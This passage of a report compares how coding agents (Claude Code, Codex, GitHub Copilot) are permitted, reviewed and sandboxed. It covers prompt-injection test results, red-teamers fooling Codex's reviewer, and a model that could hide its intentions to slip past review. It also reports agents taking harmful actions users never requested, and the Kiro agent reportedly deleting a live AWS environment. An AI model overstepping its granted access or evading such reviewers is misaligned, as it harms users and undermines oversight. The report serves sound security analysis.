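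Even so, the classifier's 89% is more than six times the testers' 14%, and ordinary differences in motivation may not explain the whole gap. The study is fairly good evidence against relying on a tired person to approve a long series of commands, but much weaker evidence about an attentive expert reviewing one important change. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

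### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, before the default changed. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the ten-point severity scale, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

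At that severity or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic reports a gap at every severity level it tested.

These percentages apply only to flagged sessions and are much higher than the rate in everyday use would be. Users also had to opt in to auto mode in those months, so those who did may have worked on different projects or had different habits from those who stayed with manual approval. Some may have avoided auto mode because their work involved live systems.

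The way sessions were flagged could distort the comparison. If the safety system flagged many auto mode sessions because Claude had attempted something that the classifier then blocked, those sessions would count toward the total without containing any harm, which would lower auto mode's percentage. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it examined or why the system flagged them, so readers cannot check whether this happened. Manual sessions may also have had less human review than the name implies, because many users had broad allow rules that let commands through without a prompt.

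Unlike the tester study, the comparison covers harm in people's own work. Both results favour auto mode, but the difference between 6.3% and 2.4% can't be taken as the effect of switching modes.

### The comparison with Codex

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test how well Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs tested the versions current on 17 July 2026, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and running each one ten times.

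| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|
| Claude Code, auto mode (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions (average of the latest Claude models) | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% |

Claude Code does better in the comparison between products, but this mostly reflects differences between the models. With no approval prompts and no classifier, the Claude models already resisted almost every attempt. If three models each faced the full set of 720, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. That left auto mode almost nothing to improve, so the test is little evidence of how well the classifier works. In Codex, many more attacks succeeded without the automatic reviewer, and adding it reduced successful attacks by about two thirds.

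None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence about other scenarios than 720 independent tests would be. Zero successes in 720 independent tests would suggest a true rate below about 0.4%.

Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to a browser through its own software, which left out the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic acknowledges that the results therefore measure the underlying models more than the complete products. It adds that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

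### Outside tests and criticism

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation that also took part in the testing, found a higher miss rate than the zero in the Trajectory Labs results. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the updated auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is not an estimate for normal use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses, and it partly reflects attacks that Anthropic had already seen.

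Both engagements were arranged with Anthropic, which also chose what to publish. There is much less independent evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a rival approval system, describes two cases in which auto mode allowed a command that the user had requested but that also had damaging side effects. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are consistent with how the classifier works, because it evaluates an action before all its effects are known.

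Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", called Anthropic's results on that problem "big claims" and wrote that he would love to believe the company had solved it for Claude.

Michael and Roesner criticised automatic reviewers as hard to inspect or adjust. Anthropic has since added a settings tab where users can view and edit the classifier's rules, and most refusals now name the rule that applied. In most sessions, refusals still don't explain why the classifier applied that rule.

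## OpenAI Codex: a sandbox first, approval second

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox than Claude Code does in auto mode, where a classifier checks most commands before they run. By default, Codex asks for approval only when an action would go outside the sandbox. It runs on the user's own computer through a command-line tool, an editor extension and the ChatGPT desktop app, and also as a cloud service.

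### Sandbox modes and approval policies

The sandbox has three modes. In `read-only`, commands cannot change files. In `workspace-write`, they can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`. `danger-full-access` removes the limits on files and network. The operating system enforces the first two modes. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Apple's Seatbelt on macOS and the kernel features Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Programs that Codex starts, such as a package manager or a test runner, inherit these limits.

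The approval policy is commonly set to `on-request` or `never`. Under `on-request`, Codex asks for approval when it needs to cross the sandbox boundary. Under `never`, it does what it can inside the boundary without asking.

| Sandbox mode | `on-request` | `never` |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Reads files; asks before editing, running commands or using the network | Only reads files |
| `workspace-write` | Reads, edits and runs commands in the workspace; asks before editing elsewhere or using the network | The same work in the workspace, with no way to ask for more |
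| `danger-full-access` | No boundary, so very little left to ask about | No boundary and no prompts |

The bottom-left cell can mislead people who want an agent that has full access but asks for approval every time. Crosley (2026), in *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired*, points out that Codex usually prompts because it needs to leave the sandbox or use the network, and full access removes both reasons. Other sources, such as connectors or the user's own rules, can still trigger prompts.

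Those rules match the start of a command and can allow it, require a prompt or forbid it. An allow rule approves the command in advance and also lets it run outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with `python`. A Python script can do nearly anything the user's account can do, so that rule gives Codex close to full access. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts a second Codex with no sandbox and no prompts.

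### The default for local work

Codex's documented defaults are the `workspace-write` sandbox mode, the `on-request` approval policy, and no network access for commands. Codex can therefore edit or delete files in the project and run its tests without asking.

Some folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's project settings. If Codex deleted every source file by mistake, the user could still restore the last commit (a saved version of the project) but would lose any work done since. Saving a commit writes to `.git`, so it normally needs approval too.

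The default restricts reading much less. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, an independent guide (Vaughan, 2026), `workspace-write` can read anywhere on the computer. Keeping private files private then depends heavily on the network block.

"Network off" applies to commands, not to Codex's separate web search tool, which is on by default. The tool returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI considers this less exposed to prompt injection but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

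A new user may not get this default in every folder. When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control, with a program such as Git recording its changes. It recommends `workspace-write` for folders that are and `read-only` for the rest, probably because version control makes a bad edit easy to undo. Depending on the set-up, Codex may also stay in `read-only` until the user says they trust the folder.

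Trust also affects what Codex loads from a project. A downloaded project can contain its own Codex settings, hooks, rules and MCP servers, which an attacker could use to widen the agent's access. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, reports that from 7 August 2026 the command-line tool prompted the user to decide whether to trust a project before loading any of these, and skipped them if the user declined. The change addressed a vulnerability that let a malicious project load an attacker's MCP servers without a prompt.

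### Permission profiles for files and domains

OpenAI uses "permission profile" more narrowly than this report does. Its profiles combine rules for files with rules for network destinations, and the approval policy is a separate setting. OpenAI's *Permissions* labelled these profiles a beta feature in mid-2026.

The three built-in profiles correspond to the three sandbox modes, but users can also write their own profiles. A developer could start from the built-in workspace profile, deny access to every file ending in `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords, and allow network access to a single domain. The older settings cannot block the reading of those files.

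Codex does not combine profiles with the older settings. If `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally uses the old setting and ignores the default profile. A user who writes a profile rule to hide a password file could lose that protection because of a `sandbox_mode` line left in another file.

### Fixing a bug under seven configurations

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug in how a program reads dates, and the fix needs a library the project doesn't have yet. Codex has to edit a file, download the library and run the tests. It can read the code in every configuration, but the other steps depend on the configuration. The outcomes below follow from OpenAI's descriptions of the settings, not from a test run.

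| Configuration | Edit the file | Install the library | Run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only`, `never` | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| `read-only`, `on-request` | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| `workspace-write`, `never` | Proceeds | Stops | Proceeds, but tests that need the library fail |
| `workspace-write`, `on-request` (the default) | Proceeds | Asks | Proceeds |
| The default with automatic review | Proceeds | A reviewer agent decides | Proceeds |
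| The default with command network on | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| `danger-full-access`, `never` | Proceeds | Proceeds | Proceeds |

By default, the developer sees one prompt, for the installation. If the developer lets that command run outside the sandbox, any script the library runs during installation also runs outside it and can reach whatever the developer's account can reach.

When network access for commands is on, running a package manager doesn't trigger an approval prompt as long as it writes only inside the workspace. Many package managers also keep a cache in the user's home folder, which could trigger the prompt. The network setting alone allows connections to any destination. To restrict them, the user also has to turn on a proxy with a list of allowed domains. The proxy has no effect unless network access is on, because it only filters connections.

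The last two rows look the same for this task but differ if something goes wrong. If a test script tried to delete the developer's photographs, the sandbox would still block it with command network on, but full access would let it succeed.

### Automatic review

OpenAI released Auto-review in late April 2026. It sends approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI had merged the reviewer into Codex's code on 13 March, according to Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026).

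OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The writable folders and network settings stay the same, and actions already allowed inside the sandbox get no extra review. When Codex asks to install the library, the reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, then judges how risky the action is and how clearly the user authorised it. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk ones. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

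After a denial, Codex is instructed to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by another route. The turn ends after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer assesses it again and may still deny it.

The reviewer usually sees the output of Codex's tools, so hostile text in a file or web page could reach it. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps such text from Claude Code's classifier.

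Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

OpenAI tested the reviewer on a separate sample of requests that users had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests users would approve, but it is little evidence of how well the reviewer catches mistakes that a tired user would have let through.

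OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety on synthetic cases. It denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent overreached, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It also denied 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block. Trajectory Labs' later comparison with Claude Code found a smaller benefit, but the two tests measured different things.

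OpenAI also reports that its red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, misled the reviewer into approving commands. It warns that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. In the illustration, 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox.

The sandbox boundary stays in place, but more actions can cross it without a person knowing. This is partly meant to make long background sessions practical, where an approved action may run before anyone sees it.

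Auto-review remained optional in early September 2026. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, still listed the user as the reviewer in the recommended mode. In the desktop app, Auto-review and full access were separate settings, and each appeared in the permissions menu only after the user enabled it. Command-line users could choose automatic review with the `--approve-for-me` flag.

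### Codex in the cloud

Codex cloud runs each task in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers, so the agent cannot reach the user's disk. During setup, the container can use the internet to install the software the user specified. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access for that environment, either in full or for a list of domains. Before the agent starts, OpenAI removes any secrets configured for the environment.

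To have the cloud version of Codex fix the date bug, the user has to include the library in the setup instructions. If Codex finds partway through the task that it needs the library, it cannot download it under the default setting. On a laptop, Codex would ask the user for approval. Cloud users therefore have to decide more in advance, but a mistaken deletion damages only the copy in the container. Allowing internet access brings back the risk of a leak, because the container holds the project's code.

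### How OpenAI limits Codex internally

An organisation can forbid settings that the product offers. OpenAI (2026) described its own configuration on 8 May in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Administrators allow only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, and employees cannot override this limit. An employee therefore cannot give Codex as much access as a customer who installs it at home can.

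OpenAI restricts Codex's network access by domain. The example configuration allows OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft login service, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. Codex needs approval to reach an unfamiliar domain. Web search may use only OpenAI's cached index.

In other respects, the employee configuration is more permissive than the public default. It turns on Auto-review and makes the whole `~/development` folder writable, while the default covers only the current project. Commands can connect to other programs on the same machine. Rules also let some read-only commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that inspect pull requests or read logs from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers.

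Overall, Codex has tighter limits on what it can do but asks for approval less often within them. OpenAI also exports logs of prompts, approval decisions and tool results, and an AI triage agent uses them to help the security team investigate alerts. The published files are examples, and OpenAI tests different configurations for different teams, so the files do not show every employee's exact settings.

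### What changed between 2025 and late 2026

According to its September 2026 documentation, Codex still limited file writes by default, as the AI Agent Index had recorded at the end of 2025. It also still blocked outgoing network access by default, as Willison had found in November 2025. Most changes affected the features around these defaults.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Web search on by default, using cached results | Wider |
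| April | Auto-review can approve actions outside the sandbox | Wider |
| By July | Profiles can block reading of chosen files | Narrower, for those who use them |
| 7 August | Trust prompt comes before project settings load | Narrower |
| 20 August | OpenAI retires the `untrusted` approval policy | Wider |
| 20 August | Projects marked as untrusted need approval for every command, unless a rule allows it | Narrower |
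| Late August | The Linux and Windows sandboxes block paths they cannot evaluate | Narrower |
| 13 November | Scripted runs ignore project settings in untrusted folders, even with `workspace-write` | Narrower |

An older OpenAI page, *Sandboxing*, called the Windows sandbox experimental and advised people to run Codex inside a Linux subsystem or a container. By mid-2026, Codex used a native sandbox on Windows.

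The `untrusted` policy was the strictest option for a folder that Codex could write to. It ran read-only commands known to be safe and asked for approval before running any command that might change something. OpenAI's replacement, `on-request`, does not ask about commands that stay inside the sandbox. Crosley suggests writing rules for individual commands, but notes that OpenAI's documentation limits those rules to commands that run outside the sandbox, so they may not restore the approval prompts lost with `untrusted`.

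OpenAI also removed `--full-auto`, a flag that set the sandbox and approvals together. Vaughan's two August posts give different releases for the removal. One also describes the flag as having no prompts, whereas OpenAI documented it as `workspace-write` with `on-request` approvals. The removal took away little access, because users can still choose the same settings separately.

When Crosley tested Codex on 25 August, it would not start with `untrusted` set, although OpenAI's page still listed the policy as an option. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's announcements, lists a fix on 18 November for permission updates and child threads that lost existing sandbox restrictions. Until users installed the fix, some sessions could have had wider access than their settings showed.

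## GitHub Copilot's cloud agent and the right to change, merge and deploy code

The Claude Code and Codex settings described so far mostly protect the developer's own computer. Software teams also have controls in the shared repository, which holds the code everyone works from. Copilot cloud agent, from the code-hosting company GitHub, relies mainly on these repository controls. GitHub called it Copilot coding agent until the spring of 2026. A user assigns it an issue (a written bug report or request), and the agent prepares a change on GitHub's servers.

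### From an edit to running software

A change usually goes through six stages:

1. **Branch.** The author edits a separate line of the code, called a branch, and pushes (uploads) it to the repository.
2. **Pull request.** The author proposes adding the branch to the main code.
3. **Review.** Other people read the change and approve it or ask for corrections.
4. **Automated checks.** Software builds the code and runs its tests. On GitHub this happens in Actions workflows, which are scripts that run on GitHub's machines or the team's own.
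5. **Merge.** The change joins the default branch, usually called `main`, which everyone else builds on.
6. **Deployment.** The new version goes onto the servers that customers use.

Each stage requires a separate right, and a person or an agent can have one without the next. Many public projects, for example, let strangers open pull requests but not merge them. Mistakes also matter more at later stages, because deleting a branch undoes the work on it, while a bad deployment can reach customers before anyone notices.

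Anyone who can write a test and start the workflow that runs the checks can run code with that workflow's secrets and permissions, because a test is a program.

If a team's workflow deploys every merge automatically, anyone who can merge code can also deploy it. Teams can separate the two rights with what GitHub calls an environment. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, an environment can require approval before a deployment continues, restrict the deployment's access to secrets and control where it deploys.

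### The default profile

GitHub limits the agent to the repository where it is working. The agent can push to one branch, either a new one whose name begins with `copilot/` or the branch of an existing pull request where a user has mentioned `@copilot`. It cannot push to the default branch.

Only people with write access to the repository can give the agent work, and it never receives comments from anyone else. According to GitHub, the agent cannot mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. The person who asked for the pull request cannot approve it either. Without that rule, a developer could get around a requirement for a second reviewer by having Copilot write the code and then approving it alone.

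GitHub also holds workflows on the agent's pull requests until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". The agent can still run the project's tests in its own temporary environment. The workflows are riskier because they may have access to secrets that GitHub keeps from the agent.

A firewall limits the agent's internet access. By default, it allows access to the hosts Copilot needs to work with GitHub and to a recommended list of sites, mostly for downloading software packages. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

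GitHub warns that the firewall is not a complete defence. It covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, not MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the environment. Sophisticated attacks may also get past it. The firewall operates only inside the GitHub Actions environment, but GitHub now also runs agent sessions in what it calls cloud sandboxes. If that limit is taken literally, the firewall does not cover those sessions, though GitHub may restrict their network access in some other way.

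### What an administrator can lift

| Limit | Default | Can an administrator lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | One | No documented setting |
| Branches the agent can push to | One, never the default branch | No documented setting |
| Approving or merging its own pull request | Forbidden | No documented setting |
| Approval by the person who requested the work | Does not count | No documented setting |
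| Actions workflows | Wait for a person | Yes, for each repository |
| Security and quality checks on the agent's code | On | Yes, for each repository |
| Firewall | On, with the recommended list | Yes, for each repository or the whole organisation |
| Approval by Copilot code review, a separate reviewing agent | Does not count | Yes, at repository, organisation or enterprise level |

GitHub added most of these options during 2026 but kept the same defaults for workflows, checks and the firewall. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced the workflow setting on 13 March, which was meant to give teams faster feedback on whether tests pass. Five days later, GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) announced that administrators could turn off individual checks, for instance if a security scan takes too long. GitHub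 had already put the firewall switch on the agent's settings page in July 2025. In April 2026, GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* announced controls for whole organisations, which can turn the firewall off in all their repositories or stop individual repositories from turning it off.

The workflow approval setting has the widest consequences. GitHub warns that, without approval, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or reach its Actions secrets. The agent's credentials still allow only simple pushes to one branch, but a workflow runs with a different token. If that token can write to the repository, a test or script written by the agent could use it to make changes the agent cannot make directly.

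Some repositories accept only signed commits, which carry cryptographic proof of who made them. Copilot's cloud agent could not work in these repositories until 3 April 2026, when it began signing its commits (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). This widened the agent's reach without any administrator choosing it. Signing makes the agent's work easier to trace, but any team that had relied on the signing requirement to keep Copilot out would have had to disable the agent explicitly.

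On 1 September, GitHub introduced the option that comes closest to removing human review. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a preview feature that lets Copilot's approval count towards the number a repository requires. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and a new commit cancels the approval, as it would cancel a person's. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had enabled automatic Copilot reviews of pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's announcement does not specify whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that its cloud agent wrote. If it does, Copilot code review could approve the cloud agent's pull requests, which the cloud agent is not allowed to approve itself.

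### One issue, from assignment to deployment

Suppose an online shop calculates sales tax incorrectly and a developer assigns the issue to Copilot. The shop's repository requires one approving review, and its production environment requires approval before each deployment. The table follows GitHub's documented rules and is not a record of an actual run.

| Stage | What happens | Must a person act? |
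|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A developer with write access assigns the issue | Yes, unless an automation starts the work |
| Coding | Copilot edits the code, runs tests and security checks, and pushes to its branch | No |
| Pull request | Copilot opens a draft, or the developer creates the pull request from the branch | Depends on how the task began |
| Workflows | Someone with write access approves the run, and does so again if Copilot pushes a correction | Yes, unless an administrator has lifted the requirement |
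| End of draft | Someone marks a draft as ready for review | Yes |
| Review | A second person approves the change | Yes, unless Copilot's approval can count |
| Merge | Someone merges, or has already turned on auto-merge | Yes |
| Deployment | Someone approves the production deployment | Yes, but only because this shop requires it |

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* specifies that in a repository requiring approvals, a developer who requests work from Copilot needs another person to approve it. If the repository requires no approvals, that developer could handle every human step alone. GitHub tells users to review the agent's work thoroughly, but merging the code does not prove that anyone read it.

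GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* explains that a person with write access can turn on auto-merge while a pull request is still waiting for reviews or checks. GitHub then merges the pull request once every requirement is met, so the person who authorised the merge may not have seen the final version of the code.

With the loosest settings, the developer would assign the issue, take the pull request out of draft and turn on auto-merge. Workflows would run automatically, and Copilot code review would approve the pull request, if GitHub accepts its approval for the cloud agent's work. If the team also deployed every merge automatically, new code could reach customers without a person reading it. This setup is far from the default, though each step uses an ordinary documented setting.

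### Agents that can merge

Unlike the cloud agent, GitHub's desktop Copilot app can merge pull requests. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* reported in June 2026 that the new app included Agent Merge, which follows a pull request through its checks and reviews. According to GitHub's documentation, once the user enables Agent Merge, the app's agent fixes whatever is blocking the pull request and merges it as soon as GitHub's rules allow. Agent Merge runs in the background and continues if the user restarts the app.

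A cloud version followed, and it appears on GitHub's blog among posts from roughly late October. It repairs failed workflows and resolves merge conflicts, which occur when two people have changed the same lines, but it leaves the merge to a person or to auto-merge. A profile for "GitHub Copilot" needs to specify which Copilot it covers, because two products and a feature share the name but differ on the right to merge.

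Claude Code and Codex usually run on a developer's machine, where they may be able to use the developer's GitHub login. Both the agent's settings and the repository limit what they can merge. Claude Code's auto mode restricts production deployments and merges that no human has approved, but it allows some pushes straight to the default branch, which Copilot's cloud agent can never make. In Codex's default local mode, a push or merge would normally trigger an approval prompt because it needs network access. In either product's most permissive mode, the repository's rules and the login's permissions are almost the only limits left.

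Some smaller tools make merging part of the agent's job. Agent Orchestrator, a program that coordinates several coding agents, uses a user's authenticated GitHub connection to watch the agents' pull requests and merge them when they are ready. Caretaker, a repository maintenance tool, has a separate merge setting with three values: `advisory`, `gate_only` and `gate_and_merge`. Its sample configuration uses `advisory` and requires one review, passing checks and no unresolved review comments before a pull request counts as ready.

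| Product and configuration | Can the agent merge? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | No | Built into GitHub |
| Copilot app with Agent Merge on | Yes | The repository's rules |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Yes, after a human has approved the pull request | The classifier, then the repository's rules |
| Codex, local default | Yes, if the user approves the command | The sandbox and prompt, then the repository's rules |
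| Agent Orchestrator | Yes, automatically | The checks and reviews it monitors |
| Caretaker | The `gate_and_merge` setting provides for it | Its readiness conditions and the repository's rules |

At least one agent appears to work this way routinely. *Autonomous PR Management* (Bob, 2026), a blog post written in the voice of an autonomous agent, describes a 147th pull request that merged without anyone pressing the button. An AI reviewer examined the code, the automated checks passed and the system merged it. According to the post, the agent produces 20 to 40 pull requests a month, mostly small ones. This is one self-reported case, so it shows that the arrangement is possible but not how common it is.

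### How often projects merge agents' pull requests

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. All were from projects with at least 100 stars. The merge counts and rates below come from that study. Dividing the merge counts by the merge rates gives the totals for Copilot, Cursor and Cognition's Devin.

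| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Share merged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 18,004 | 82.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 2,139 | 43.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 2,595 | 53.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 1,005 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 271 | 59.0% |
| **All five** | **33,596** | **24,014** | **71.5%** |

The overall figure mostly reflects Codex, which opened nearly two thirds of the pull requests. Projects merged about 51% of the other four agents' pull requests. They also merged documentation changes more often (84%) than changes meant to improve performance (55%).

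These rates are a poor way to rank the agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) started with the same 33,596 pull requests but kept only closed ones with a review or comment from someone other than the creator, in projects with certain open-source licences. With this filter, Copilot's rate rose from 43% to 68%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the highest acceptance rate for Claude, which is third in the table above. The Copilot data in the filtered set also cover only 11 weeks from May 2025, shortly after the agent's release and well before GitHub added the 2026 options.

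A pull request can also fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of its code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which surveys this research, reports that most rejections checked by hand happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, it was a duplicate, or its build or tests failed.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones needed no further changes, so about 46% of all the pull requests were merged exactly as submitted. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* notes, however, that projects merged fewer of the Claude Code pull requests than of human ones by the same developers.

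Who merges the code is harder to establish. Copilot's cloud agent cannot merge pull requests, so a person or another tool must have merged its work. If an agent uses its owner's login, GitHub's records may show the owner's name even when the agent did the merging. Comments offer some indirect evidence. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no human comment on 1,249 of 11,048 closed pull requests, about 11%, in projects with at least 500 stars.

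*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, counts the fixes that projects merged or rejected without any text from a human. Projects merged 264 Codex fixes this way and rejected 101. They merged 41 Copilot fixes and rejected 70, and merged 10 Devin fixes and rejected 72. Reviewers may still have read the merged fixes carefully, since a reviewer with no objections has little reason to write anything.

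The same study's findings on silent decisions on Copilot's fixes are more worrying. The merged and rejected fixes had descriptions of similar length and changed similar amounts of code, but the merged ones came from repositories that had previously merged more of Copilot's work, 13 pull requests compared with 1.5. Across the agents, a repository's past merge rate also strongly predicted acceptance, and each additional ten percentage points went with about 30% higher odds. Reviewers may be approving out of habit, as Claude Code's users seem to do with prompts. It is equally possible that some projects give agents more suitable tasks and so have good reason to keep merging the results.

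### The Kiro incident at Amazon Web Services

An agent with deployment rights can affect a live system immediately. The best-known reported case involves Kiro, the AI coding agent of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, stopped working for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China.

The *Financial Times* reported the story, citing unnamed Amazon employees. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro caused the outage when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a repost of a later *Financial Times* article, adds that engineers had allowed Kiro to make the changes. It also mentions a second incident, which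 Amazon said did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

Amazon confirmed the outage but blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It called the disruption extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions. According to Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages*, Amazon said the engineer's role had been set up wrongly and allowed deployment without further approval. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records both accounts and treats Kiro's part as reported, not established.

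The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, despite the argument over blame. Feedbagel's *Amazon's AI coding assistant Kiro caused 13-hour AWS outage in China*, a summary of The Verge's report, says that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change before it can push it, but that it had its operator's permissions. If so, a mistake in one engineer's access carried over to the agent.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that does not show that an engineer would have chosen to. The claim that Kiro chose to delete it is based on anonymous sources, so the case is better evidence about permissions than about the agent's judgement.

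Copilot's cloud agent is less exposed to this failure because GitHub gives the agent its own narrow credentials. An administrator who assigns it an issue does not pass on the right to merge or deploy. But if the team's workflow deploys every merge without further approval, a destructive change can still reach the live system once somebody merges it.

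## Passwords, keys and tokens given to coding agents

According to the press reports, Kiro could delete a live environment because it had its operator's permissions. Coding agents on a developer's own computer often get their access in much the same way. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists what an agent typically finds there: an SSH key, a GitHub access token, a saved login for a cloud provider, and a token for publishing software packages. These are bearer secrets, meaning that a service accepts them from anyone who presents them, on any machine.

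### Four routes to a credential

| Route | What the agent can see | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherited.** The agent starts with the user's environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts) and can open the user's key files | The credential itself, along with any others it can read on the machine | Anything the credentials allow, from any machine if someone copies them |
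| **Stored.** A person saves a secret in the product's settings, and the product passes it to the agent | The credential itself, but only those that somebody chose to store | Anything the stored credential allows |
| **Short-lived.** A service issues a token for one task | The token | What the task requires, until the token expires |
| **Proxied.** A program outside the agent's environment adds the credential to the agent's requests | A placeholder, or nothing | Anything the credential allows at the destinations the proxy accepts |

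A product can combine these, for example by sending some requests through a proxy and passing other secrets to the agent directly.

For companies that deploy agents in high-security settings, Anthropic recommends a proxy that holds the keys. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy checks the destination against a list, adds the key and forwards the request. A prompt injection can't extract a key that the agent never receives, but it can still misuse the agent's access. For example, a hijacked agent with broad rights on GitHub could publish private code without seeing the token.

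Proxies also take work to set up. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a general-purpose proxy has to decrypt each request before it can insert a key, and some programs ignore proxy settings. It is easier to keep a secret in encrypted storage and load it into the agent's environment when needed, but OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can read the secret once it is loaded.

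### What four products give their agents

**Claude Code on a laptop** inherits the user's credentials, and even with its sandbox on, commands can read credential files by default. According to Apache Magpie, a framework that handles unpublished vulnerability reports, an ordinary agent session with open network access could leak cloud and SSH credentials by accident or because of an instruction hidden in an incoming report.

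In June 2026, the documented protection for a key file was a general rule against reading its path. By October, Anthropic had added two settings specifically for credentials. "Deny" blocks the file or removes the variable. "Mask" lets a command use a credential without seeing it, which for a GitHub token works like this:

1. Claude Code gives the command a placeholder in place of the token.
2. The command sends the placeholder to GitHub as if it were real.
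3. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the user has allowed this destination, then swaps in the real token.
4. If a malicious script sends the placeholder to a destination the user has not allowed, the real token does not go with it.

Neither setting protects anything until the user turns on the sandbox and lists each credential individually, as Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials. Masking also requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely, so programs that need it stop working inside the sandbox. Claude's own file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so a user who masks a key file also needs a permission rule to stop the tool from opening it.

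Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy that runs on the user's computer and adds the key to the agent's requests to its model provider. The agent works inside Docker's sandbox and receives only a placeholder.

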